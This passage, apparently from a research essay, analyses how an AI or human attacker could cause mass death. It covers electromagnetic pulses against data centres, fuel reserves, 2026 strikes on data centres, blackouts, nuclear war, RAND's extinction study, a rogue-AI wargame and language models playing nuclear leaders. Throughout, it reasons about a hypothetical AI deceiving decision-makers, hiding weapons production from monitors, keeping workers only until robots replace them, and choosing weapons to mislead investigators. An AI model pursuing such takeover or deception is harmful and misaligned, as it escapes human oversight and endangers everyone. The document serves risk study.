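| 40 decibels | 500 V/m | 5 V | 50 V | 500 V |
| 60 decibels | 50 V/m | 0.5 V | 5 V | 50 V |

The metal-clad building reduces the voltage across a centimetre of wiring from 500 to 50. That is still about 50 times the voltage modern chips run on, but it would last only a few tens of billionths of a second and carry very little energy. E1 delivers about 0.115 joules per square metre at its peak. If a centimetre of wiring collects energy from about a square centimetre, it would receive about 12 millionths of a joule outside the building. Inside, it would receive a hundredth of that, because energy falls with the square of the field. A static shock strong enough to feel carries far more energy, and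 Vermeer notes that modern electronics often have some protection against static.

The server's metal case would provide more shielding, though its air vents and cable openings would let some of the pulse in. If the case added another 20 decibels, the voltage across a centimetre would fall to 5 volts. In an average part of the exposed area, where the field is 12 per cent of its peak, that voltage would be less than one volt.

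The longer conductors in the table are more worrying. A server hall contains many metres of copper cable for power and short data links. Even behind 20 decibels of shielding, a metre of cable without its own shield could pick up thousands of volts and carry them into the equipment at each end. Shielded cable would pick up much less if its outer metal layer connects to the equipment's case all the way round. Savage and colleagues warn that connecting the layer to the case with a single long thin wire works badly at the high frequencies in E1.

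Cables that enter from outside are an even bigger weakness. The simple multiplication does not work for them, because light travels only about seven metres during the main part of E1, so the pulse reaches different parts of a long cable at different times. Savage and colleagues instead modelled a wire 100 metres long and five metres above the ground, and calculated currents of up to hundreds of amps. The building's metal walls do not reduce a current already flowing through them along a cable.

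Engineers can stop most of that current where the cable enters. A surge protector can divert it into the ground, and a filter can block frequencies that the cable doesn't normally carry. If a cable brought in 200 amps, to use an invented figure, a protector that diverted 99 per cent would let 2 amps through, and one that diverted 99.9 per cent would let 0.2 through. Fibre-optic cables with no metal in them carry none of this current, and large data centres already use fibre for most of their outside data links. But their power still has to come in through metal cables, and many of the connections to outdoor cooling equipment and generators are also metal. The controls on that equipment could fail even if the servers inside were unharmed.

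Full protection is possible but expensive. The US military puts important electronics in heavily shielded buildings, but In Compliance Magazine's *Applying the IEC SC 77C Standards* notes that commercial companies normally cannot afford to do this for everything they own.

### The missing test of AI hardware

None of the studies described here tested a modern AI server or a working data centre. Savage and colleagues came closest, with pulse tests on grid controllers, an ordinary PC and a network switch in 2010 or earlier. It is unclear whether anyone has published a test of AI chips. Armed forces may have relevant results, since much of the research on E1 is secret.

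A test would have to distinguish permanent damage from an upset, in which a machine crashes or corrupts data but works again after a restart. The difference matters a great deal to an AI. If every server in a hall crashed but none was damaged, the AI could run again once a person or surviving software restarted them. It would also matter whether the machines were switched on, because a weak pulse can open a path through a circuit and let the machine's own power supply destroy it, as Savage and colleagues explain. Disconnected spare chips in a metal cabinet would be much safer, as would a disk holding the AI's weights.

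Vermeer considers it highly uncertain how much damage even a HEMP's peak field would do, because the result depends on the building, the cables and the design of each device. Testing one server in a laboratory would therefore answer only part of the question, and he sees no practical way to find out short of causing an actual HEMP. An AI planning to use a HEMP could not be confident that its own hardware would survive, nor could people be confident that using one against an AI would destroy it.

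Claims that a pulse would kill an AI go well beyond the current evidence, and an AI might survive even severe damage. If a pulse destroyed 95 per cent of the chips at a site with 100,000, the remaining 5,000 could still run five copies of a model that needs 1,000 chips, the upper end of Shulman's estimate. The AI would also need electricity, and workers or robots to collect and reconnect the surviving chips. The evidence that a HEMP could cut off the power is much better than the evidence that it would destroy the chips, so an AI with no independent electricity supply would have good reason to fear a pulse even if its servers could withstand one.

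## Observed damage: blackouts, data-centre outages and the effects of nuclear war

A large data centre can keep all its computers running when it loses grid power, as long as its backup equipment works. Batteries take over at once, but they usually last only minutes. In that time, diesel generators start up and begin powering the computers and the cooling. If the generators fail to start, a hall full of AI chips soon shuts down because the batteries run out or the chips overheat. If the generators start, the site can run until it uses up its fuel or they break down. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that fuel stored at the site can last up to 96 hours, twice as long as at the Italian data centre at Ponte San Pietro.

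### How much fuel a data centre needs

A diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A site that draws 100 megawatts, or 100,000 kilowatts, therefore needs

100,000 kW × 24 h × 0.27 L/kWh = 648,000 litres a day

Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* gives a figure equivalent to 0.28 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The company sells gas generators that compete with diesel, but its figure is consistent with the physics. *Diesel generators*, a chapter in a university textbook, puts the efficiency of diesel generators at 30 to 40 per cent. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, so a generator burns between 0.25 and 0.33 litres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it produces.

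Four days of fuel for this site is about 2.6 million litres. After that it would need roughly one tanker lorry an hour, day and night. Mansfield Energy's *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability*, which cites the consultancy McKinsey, makes the same calculation for Northern Virginia, where more than 300 data centres drew 4,140 megawatts in 2024. Running them all on diesel would take nearly 7 million US gallons a day (about 26 million litres) and 40 lorries an hour. Hospitals and waterworks would also need those lorries in a regional blackout.

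Generators are more plentiful than fuel. Latitude Media reports that Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 of them for data centres by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of 27,000 megawatts. But generators wear out, and Mission Critical Magazine notes that sites in the two lower tiers of the industry's reliability scale can use ones meant to run for only a couple of hundred hours a year. A continuous blackout would use up 200 hours in just over eight days.

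These figures all assume that the whole site keeps running, but an AI that only needed to survive could switch most of it off. The fuel that supplies 100 megawatts for 96 hours could supply 2 megawatts for 200 days. At a rough guess, 2 megawatts would power 1,000 chips and their cooling, enough to run one copy of a large model. The fuel would probably last less than 200 days in practice, because diesel can deteriorate in storage and the site would need a small generator that kept working that long, but it would still be a large reserve for a single copy.

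### Data centres that lost the grid and kept running

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper mostly about the legal obstacles to such a shutdown, cites two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia has had two such incidents. In July 2024 a high-voltage line failed and about 70 data centres disconnected from the grid. In February 2025 another line malfunctioned and about 40 switched to backup power at the same moment. Those 40 had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, according to a press report quoted on the blog MishTalk.

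Data centres switch automatically to backup power to protect their equipment from unsteady voltage, but this leaves the grid with far more electricity than it can use. C3, a conservative climate group, quotes a Reuters account that the grid operator and the local utility had to cut power stations' output to avoid blackouts that could have spread across the region. Protecting the computers could therefore have left people nearby without power.

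These incidents tested how well data centres switch to backup power, but gave little evidence of how long they can run on it, because the grid was still working and they could soon return to it.

Some developers want to avoid the grid altogether. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a risk-analysis firm that tracks 12 projects that would generate most of their own electricity, with a planned total of 10,600 megawatts. In July 2026, a much smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel instead. An AI at such a site would have less to lose from an attack on the grid, though it would still need someone to supply gas. If many of these projects go ahead, AI systems will become less vulnerable to blackouts without any change in how vulnerable people are.

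### Strikes on data centres in 2026

During 2026, drones and missiles struck data centres in at least four countries. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. AWS warned at the time that recovery would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In September, AWS concluded that it could not restore access to data held only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

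Backups made a similar difference in Ukraine. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the web-hosting company MiroHost, whose employees were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. Two days later, another attack damaged a Kyiv data centre run by the telecommunications company Datagroup, but its services continued from backup sites. The next day, a third company, Cosmonova, had to shut down its data centre, which took several television channels off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

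Ukraine retaliated between 8 and 11 October with drone strikes on three of the six data centres that belong to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Two of them, at Sasovo and Vladimir, stopped working altogether, and Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that several modules failed at the third, in Kaluga. Russians had trouble making payments, sending email and finding their way around.

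A month later, Yandex had recovered 97.16 per cent of the affected customer data, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. The rest had no backup and was permanently lost, but customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

The hardware was harder to replace. All three of Yandex's supercomputers were at Sasovo and Vladimir, the two sites that stopped operating. Yandex used the two at Sasovo to develop and train AI models, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. Nobody outside Yandex seems to know how badly the machines were damaged, but they run on American chips that sanctions make very difficult for Russia to buy. Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, a Serbian summary of reporting by the Moscow Times, says the sites struck in October accounted for about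 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) think repairs could take months or years.

A Russian ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a Datagroup data centre on 19 October, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) relays a Russian claim to have hit a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December, but the extent of the damage is unknown.

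These were mostly ordinary cloud-computing sites, much smaller than the largest AI data centres. The Kaluga site, which Yandex calls its most powerful, had a grid connection of 49 megawatts in 2024. A bigger campus could lose one building and keep the others running, just as Kaluga lost only some of its modules. But size would not help if a shared power supply were damaged, and big sites are harder to defend.

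Russia attacked Ukraine's data centres even though its own were probably more vulnerable. A former head of Yandex in Ukraine estimates that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, whereas Ukraine's are widely scattered. A Russian blogger who supports the war wrote that both sides had previously treated such attacks as an informal red line. In the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*, Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War thinks that Russia was willing to accept the risk. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, thinks that the Russians did not expect Ukraine's retaliation to go so far so quickly. If he is right, Russia underestimated its own loss, a mistake that the usability condition allows for.

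### What a blackout does to people

At 12.33 on 28 April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power for around ten hours. Trains stopped, and traffic lights, cash machines, telephones and internet connections failed. Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025) reports that almost all supplies in Spain had returned by the next morning, so a data centre with two days of fuel would still have had most of it left.

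Eight people died as a result of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal before the power came back, according to Euro Weekly News' *Spain’s 2025 blackout one year on* (2026). Three members of a family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning after they ran a generator indoors to power medical equipment. A woman in Madrid died in a candle fire. In Portugal, a 77-year-old who depended on a ventilator died when its battery ran out and help arrived late.

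The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a preprint, compares actual deaths with statistical estimates of how many would have occurred without the blackout. It finds little excess on the day itself but 167 extra deaths (plausible range 28 to 300) in Spain over the next two days, mainly among women aged 85 and over. It finds no clear excess in Portugal.

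*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025) reaches a similar central estimate for Spain of 147 excess deaths over three days, 4.2 per cent more than expected. But the range is from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so the blackout may have had no effect on the total. Both studies cover the same few days in the same country, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the preprint's estimate is right, the blackout killed between three and four people per million in Spain.

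That blackout was short and came in spring, when few homes needed much heating. A blackout of several weeks in winter would be far more dangerous, because homes would lose heating while water and medical care were also failing. Ukraine has come closer to this. Xinhua's *Russia strikes multiple Ukrainian energy facilities, data center overnight* (2026) quotes President Zelensky as saying that Russian strikes on 14 October 2026 damaged 26 facilities in the country's power system and cut off power to at least 600,000 people.

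The table compares a blackout's effects on a data centre with its effects on the people around it. The first two rows describe real blackouts, while the last two are mostly inference.

| Time since the grid failed | Data centre with working backup | People nearby |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Batteries and then generators take over | Trains and traffic lights stop; phones and cash machines begin to fail |
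| First day | Runs normally on stored fuel | Home ventilators and oxygen machines stop; fires and fumes kill some people |
| Second to fourth day | Needs fuel deliveries or has to switch computers off | Deaths rise among the very old; some areas run short of water |
| Following weeks | Stops, or runs a small part of its computers | Cold, dirty water and lack of medicine could kill large numbers |

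An attack on the grid could therefore kill people within hours, while a well-supplied data centre might keep running normally for days. But a data centre that runs out of fuel stops entirely, although its computers can start again when the power returns. Most people can get through several days without electricity, and Spain's blackout killed a tiny fraction of the population.

A blackout would do little direct harm to an AI that could end it within a few days or that had its own power station. A longer blackout would outlast the data centre's reserves, and it would also harm an AI that still needed human workers, because they would be trying to keep their own families warm and fed. A human attacker gains nothing from those reserves and would have to live without power from the first minute, unless the attack took place in another country.

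### Blast, fire and fallout

According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, the heat of a nuclear explosion can burn people and start fires kilometres away. The shock wave then wrecks buildings and can start more fires in the rubble.

Most data centres are above ground and not designed to withstand a nuclear explosion. The explosions in the 2026 strikes were vastly smaller, yet fire and water still disabled several sites. A data centre would probably have to be well outside the zone of blast and fire to keep working. Even there, it would be likely to lose grid power and its network links, and the weapon's electromagnetic pulse might reach it.

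Fallout is radioactive dust that comes back down after a nuclear explosion, much of it within a day if the weapon exploded near the ground. Chips can generally tolerate a much larger dose of radiation than a human body can, so a data centre under fallout might keep running when nobody could safely go outside to repair its generators or bring fuel.

Radiation from fallout weakens quickly. By a common rule of thumb, it falls to a tenth of its level each time the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. If the level is 100 units after one hour, it will be about 10 after seven hours and 1 after two days. By then a site with 48 hours of fuel would be about to run out, and radiation in the worst-affected areas might still be too strong for a repair crew. An AI that had robots could send the robots out earlier.

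### Soot and famine

Hunger might cause the most widespread deaths in a large nuclear war. Burning cities would release soot, and the hottest fires might carry some of it into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Soot could stay there for years and block sunlight, whereas rain and contact with the ground remove it from the lower air within days or weeks. The land would cool quickly, and rainfall would change within about two weeks. Crops would then fail in countries that had taken no part in the war.

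The severity of these effects is very uncertain. The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for researchers to model, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, but it did not model them or estimate how many people each would kill. It also excluded fallout from its study. It criticised earlier work that assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have, and thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

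Much of the doubt is about the fires. Researchers do not know how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, or how much of that soot would rise above the rain. The errors in these estimates multiply. If the estimates of the amount of soot and the share that reaches the stratosphere could each be three times too high or too low, the highest estimate for soot in the stratosphere would be 81 times the lowest.

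*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided over the effects. At the launch of the National Academies study, its committee urged researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. An opinion article at Common Dreams mentions recent research suggesting that a nuclear winter could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. That range is too wide to be useful except as a sign of how serious the worst cases would be.

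Soot would do almost no direct harm to computers, and colder air would make them slightly easier to cool. As the table shows, soot would affect them mainly through their power supply and the people who maintain them.

| Effect of nuclear war | On human bodies | On machines and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Blast and fire | Deaths and severe injuries | Destruction of data centres, factories and power stations within range |
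| Fallout | Radiation sickness, and cancers later | Little direct harm, but nobody can do repairs for a time |
| Soot in the stratosphere | Hunger, possibly across the world | Weak solar power, and less hydroelectric power where rainfall declines |
| Collapse of trade | Shortages of food and medicine | Shortages of fuel, spare parts and new chips |

Soot from burning cities could harm a human attacker even if it won the war. A country might destroy its enemy's arsenal before the enemy could fire and still lose its own harvests to the smoke. If the more severe models are right, a large first strike would be self-defeating even if it succeeded militarily. A leader who doubted those models, or who cared only about a few people in a well-stocked shelter, would be less deterred.

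Crop failure would not harm a self-sufficient AI. The soot would reduce its solar and hydroelectric power, but it could make up the loss with nuclear or gas-fired stations if it had them. The greater threat would be blast and fire destroying its data centres and chip factories, and the extent of that damage would depend on where they are.

### How concentrated AI computing is

Latitude Media reports that Virginia is believed to host more than a third of the world's hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that run cloud services and AI. Many are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, D.C., so a war that reached the capital could destroy a good deal of computing power even if nobody targeted the data centres.

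Individual projects are also becoming very large. According to a magazine article reposted by the AI Incident Database, Colossus, a data centre where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models, and two other xAI sites nearby will together need almost 2,000 megawatts when fully running. That is about half of what all of Northern Virginia's data centres drew in 2024. In the United Arab Emirates, the first plans for a campus called Stargate covered ten square miles, though the project is reportedly under review following Iran's threats.

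Most hyperscale sites are outside Virginia, however, and an AI would not need a giant data centre to keep running. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have made it. A war that destroyed every giant campus could stop the training of large models for years and still leave many sites able to run existing ones.

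Personal computers are even more widely spread, but they would be a poor fallback for the largest models. If each home computer had 16 gigabytes of memory to spare, a single copy of a two-terabyte model would need 125 of them. They would have to pass data over ordinary internet connections, so the model would run extremely slowly, and it would stop if the network failed. Colgan and colleagues warn that some AI agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. In some cases, only the small program that directs the agent may move, while the model keeps running in a data centre. A smaller model could run on one computer without a network, but it would probably be much less capable, and it would still need electricity.

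## Scenario studies and simulated crises

No AI has attempted mass destruction, so researchers study hypothetical attacks. Some write scenarios and check whether each step could happen. Others run games in which officials or language models make the decisions. Neither method can prove what an AI would do, but a detailed scenario can reveal problems that researchers could miss in a general argument, such as who would keep the computers running after an attack.

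### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND paper on using a HEMP against an AI, led the study with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a catastrophe that left a few thousand people alive, because the species might recover.

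Vermeer's team first considered nuclear war. It concluded that launching all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries would probably still leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways the team thought an AI might bring about a nuclear attack. A government could give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons if safeguards were weak. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

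The RAND team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100 per cent lethal, and that the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, is more cautious, saying that the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. The two statements are compatible because a disease could kill nearly everyone who catches it and still not reach isolated communities.

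The third method was to heat the planet deliberately. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave humans nowhere to live. This method came closest to disproving the team's hypothesis, although the team could not say what an AI would contribute. The AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring.

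The table lists RAND's conclusions alongside the harm each method would probably do to an AI's hardware. The last column is an inference from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Method | RAND's conclusion about extinction | Probable harm to AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause it | Large: blast, fire, electromagnetic pulse and loss of power |
| Pathogens | Possible, but the likelihood is unknown | None directly; large indirectly if people still maintain the hardware |
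| Deliberate heating | A true threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Gradual: harder cooling, and loss of workers if it still needs them |

RAND could not dismiss two methods of attack, disease and changes to the atmosphere. Both can reach people almost anywhere, whereas an explosion destroys a single place, and no attacker has enough bombs for every place where people live. Both would also leave buildings and computer hardware intact. RAND's conclusions therefore fit Shulman's argument about biological weapons, although RAND based them on whether people would survive rather than on protecting computers.

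### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could exterminate humanity only if it met four requirements. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions long enough to succeed, and keep running without people to maintain it.

Two of the requirements conflict. The AI would need human helpers to prepare the attack but would then have to manage without them, so robots would have to take over in between. The timing would be difficult because isolated communities would survive the first wave of deaths, and the AI would have to find and kill them after society had collapsed. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. A large grid would probably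 run unattended for only days or weeks, so an AI without its own power supply would have only that long to finish the attack.

RAND also considered an attacker who combined methods. A pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons killed many of the survivors. But nuclear weapons would endanger an AI's data centres, which a pathogen would not. The combination would suit an AI whose hardware was far from any target, or a human who didn't care what was left.

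### What 99.99 per cent lethality means

To show how hard extinction would be, Vermeer imagines a pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the number of survivors would be

8,200,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 820,000

That is far more than the few thousand people he thinks could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 people alive, a disease would have to kill about 99.99995 per cent of the world's population.

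The calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If *a* is the share of people infected and *f* is the share of infected people who die, then a population of *N* would have

*N* × (1 − *a* × *f*)

survivors. If 1 per cent of people avoided infection, 82 million would survive even a disease that killed everyone who caught it. That is a hundred times as many as in Vermeer's example, which is why isolated communities matter so much to RAND's conclusion.

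Still, 820,000 survivors could be in serious trouble. One person in 10,000 would be alive, so a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none. The survivors would have to find one another and grow food. RAND warned that extinction could follow a collapse, because a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

An AI that needs human workers could lose their support long before humanity died out. If 30 million people sustain today's AI systems, which would fit Cotra's guess, only about 3,000 of them would survive Vermeer's imaginary disease, and they would be scattered across many countries and trades. The same attack could still leave hundreds of times more people than humanity needs to recover. Unless such an AI is willing to lose its hardware, it has a reason to stop long before killing everyone, so the difficulty of killing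 everyone does little to restrain it.

### Would an AI need to kill everyone at once?

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that those who seize power seldom kill all the people they want to rule, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause human extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

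A reader replied that this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could cause extinction. The Observatory answered that control makes the killing easier, because a ruler can order some people to kill others or to build weapons for a purpose they do not understand. It also objected that RAND gave no reason a more advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods in the study.

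The reply is right on the main point. An AI with secure control would not need to reach every isolated community within weeks, so an early failure to kill everyone would no longer save humanity. The AI could keep its human workers alive while they built the robots that would replace them, and it could shield or move its hardware before using a weapon that might damage it. RAND's fourth requirement would still apply, but the AI could meet it after taking power.

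But the reply makes gaining control most of the difficulty, and Rotterdam is poor evidence that this would be easy. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army, which then occupied the country. The Dutch could also expect most of their people to survive the occupation. People who thought an AI meant to exterminate them would have much less reason to surrender, and some countries fight on after far heavier losses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so this limit may not last.

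Control would also change the AI's motives. If people could no longer threaten the AI, it would gain little by killing them, unless it wanted the land, energy or materials they used. It would also lose little by killing them once it no longer needed them. The Observatory's argument shows that an AI in control could exterminate people without hurry, but whether it would depends on its goals, which neither side claims to know.

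### Extinction sorted by who intends it

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) ask who would want the killing, a question RAND left out. They divide AI-driven extinction into five categories. In the first, nobody intends to kill. In the other four, a state, an institution, individuals or an AI does. A case that fits several categories goes into the earliest one. A case counts as intentional even if the intent was to kill only some people, as long as nearly everyone dies as a result.

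Each category has its own story. In the unintentional one, robots take over almost all work and become the main producers and customers. Owners find that covering farmland with solar panels and other machinery pays better than growing food, and the pollution that harms people does not harm the machines. Most of the remaining humans starve. This challenges RAND's view that extinction would require an actor who sought it. RAND reached that view about nuclear weapons, pathogens and heating. In this story, people die because an economy that no longer depends on them competes with them for the resources they need.

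In the story about states, automation lets countries manage without much trade, so they have less to lose from war. They then give fleets of drones fixed instructions to retaliate when a rival crosses a line. One small violation sets off a larger response, and the machines keep fighting as the people die. Dependence on foreign workers and goods can restrain a country much as dependence on people can restrain an AI, and robots could weaken both restraints.

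The story about institutions is the most useful for comparing human and AI attackers. In it, a robotics company owns machines that can mine, manufacture and build more machines. During an armed conflict with governments, the company secretly develops a biological weapon and a vaccine for its own staff. After another government attack on the industry, it releases the weapon and offers the vaccine in negotiations. The negotiations fail and most people die.

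An ordinary human attacker with a vaccine would still be exposed to the collapse that followed, but the company's robots might do much of the work that the dead had done. AI would then give human attackers more than technical advice, because it would bring their position closer to that of a self-sufficient AI. But the attackers could still catch the disease if the vaccine failed, and they might care about people outside the company.

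In the final story, an AI takes over with the support of a minority of humans, and a war between its supporters and its opponents kills a large part of humanity. The AI keeps the survivors comfortable until it has secretly built a robot economy that no longer needs them, and then exterminates them. The Observatory had this order of events in mind.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and do not present them as inevitable. The robotics company's machines can do almost any human job by 2027 and sustain their own production by 2029, a faster timeline than even Cotra considers more likely than not. The five categories are more dependable than the stories, because they cover every case by definition. But the rule of taking the earliest category can hide an AI's part in an attack. If an AI tricked a government into starting a nuclear war,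 the result would count as extinction by a state, since the government intended to kill.

In the story about individuals, people who want humanity dead rehearse an attack with their AI systems in a simulated world until they have removed the plan's weak points. Like other AI assistance, rehearsal would mainly raise their chance of success, *p*. Researchers can test whether AI gives real people much practical help. Language models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but these tests do not measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) presents the largest public randomised trial of how a language model affects novices' performance in work with both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers fixed their plan of analysis before they learned which participants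 had used AI, and independent judges assessed the outcomes. The trial measures one part of *p*, for models that are now more than a year old. It cannot show how many people would want to use the help, or whether fear of infection would stop them.

### Telling a rogue AI from a human attacker

A government under attack might not know which of these categories it was in. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that began with this problem. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Fifty people took part in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

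The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The scenario then moved forward a week, and the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories, but they had not communicated or indicated their goals.

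The players' response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the three main possibilities called for different treatment of China.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
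| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could not mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. If it blamed China for an attack by a rogue AI, it might start a war with the country whose help it needed most. If it blamed a rogue AI for an attack by China, sharing information about damaged networks could help China strike again.

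The threat of retaliation might deter a state but have little effect on a rogue AI, which would even benefit if its victims retaliated against each other. Isolating data centres could directly hurt an AI running in them, but would do little to a human group that had finished using its AI tools before the attack.

Computer evidence might not identify the attacker either, because traces of AI agents would be consistent with both a rogue AI and a state or terrorist group that had given the agents their orders. The players wanted ways to establish who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

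With a weapon of mass destruction, the choice of weapon could offer a clue. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of a rogue AI at 10 per cent. They think such an AI would choose a HEMP in 5 per cent of cases, and a human attacker in 20 per cent. After a HEMP, the chance that an AI was responsible would be

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.027, or about 3 per cent

If investigators thought an AI would choose a pathogen in 80 per cent of cases and a human in 20 per cent, a deliberate epidemic would raise their estimate of the chance that an AI was responsible from 10 to 31 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the choice of weapon could be a useful clue without being decisive, since a human would still be the more likely suspect. An AI that knew how investigators reasoned could also choose a weapon to mislead them. In a cyberattack like the one in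 the exercise, the clue would hardly help, because both kinds of attacker could use the same method.

For these reasons, the players looked for responses that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening cyber defences for essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they discussed how to strike back, and some raised the possibility of using EMP weapons. By then the agents had spread so far that many players doubted an effective response was possible.

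The exercise is good evidence of what well-informed people would want to know in such a crisis, but weaker evidence of what a government would do. Each run lasted only two hours, and the players learned the attacker's identity for certain after a week of scenario time, whereas real investigators might never learn it. Nobody played the AI, so the exercise could not test how a rogue AI would choose its targets or weapons.

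The exercise is one of a series. Girven, who works on it, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on a companion exercise about biology and use it to propose better disease surveillance and early warning. Those measures would be useful against both human and AI attackers.

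### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Experiments in which AI models make the decisions come closer to testing how an AI would use a weapon. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

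In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The choices ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numerical ranking. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only that model learned what had happened.

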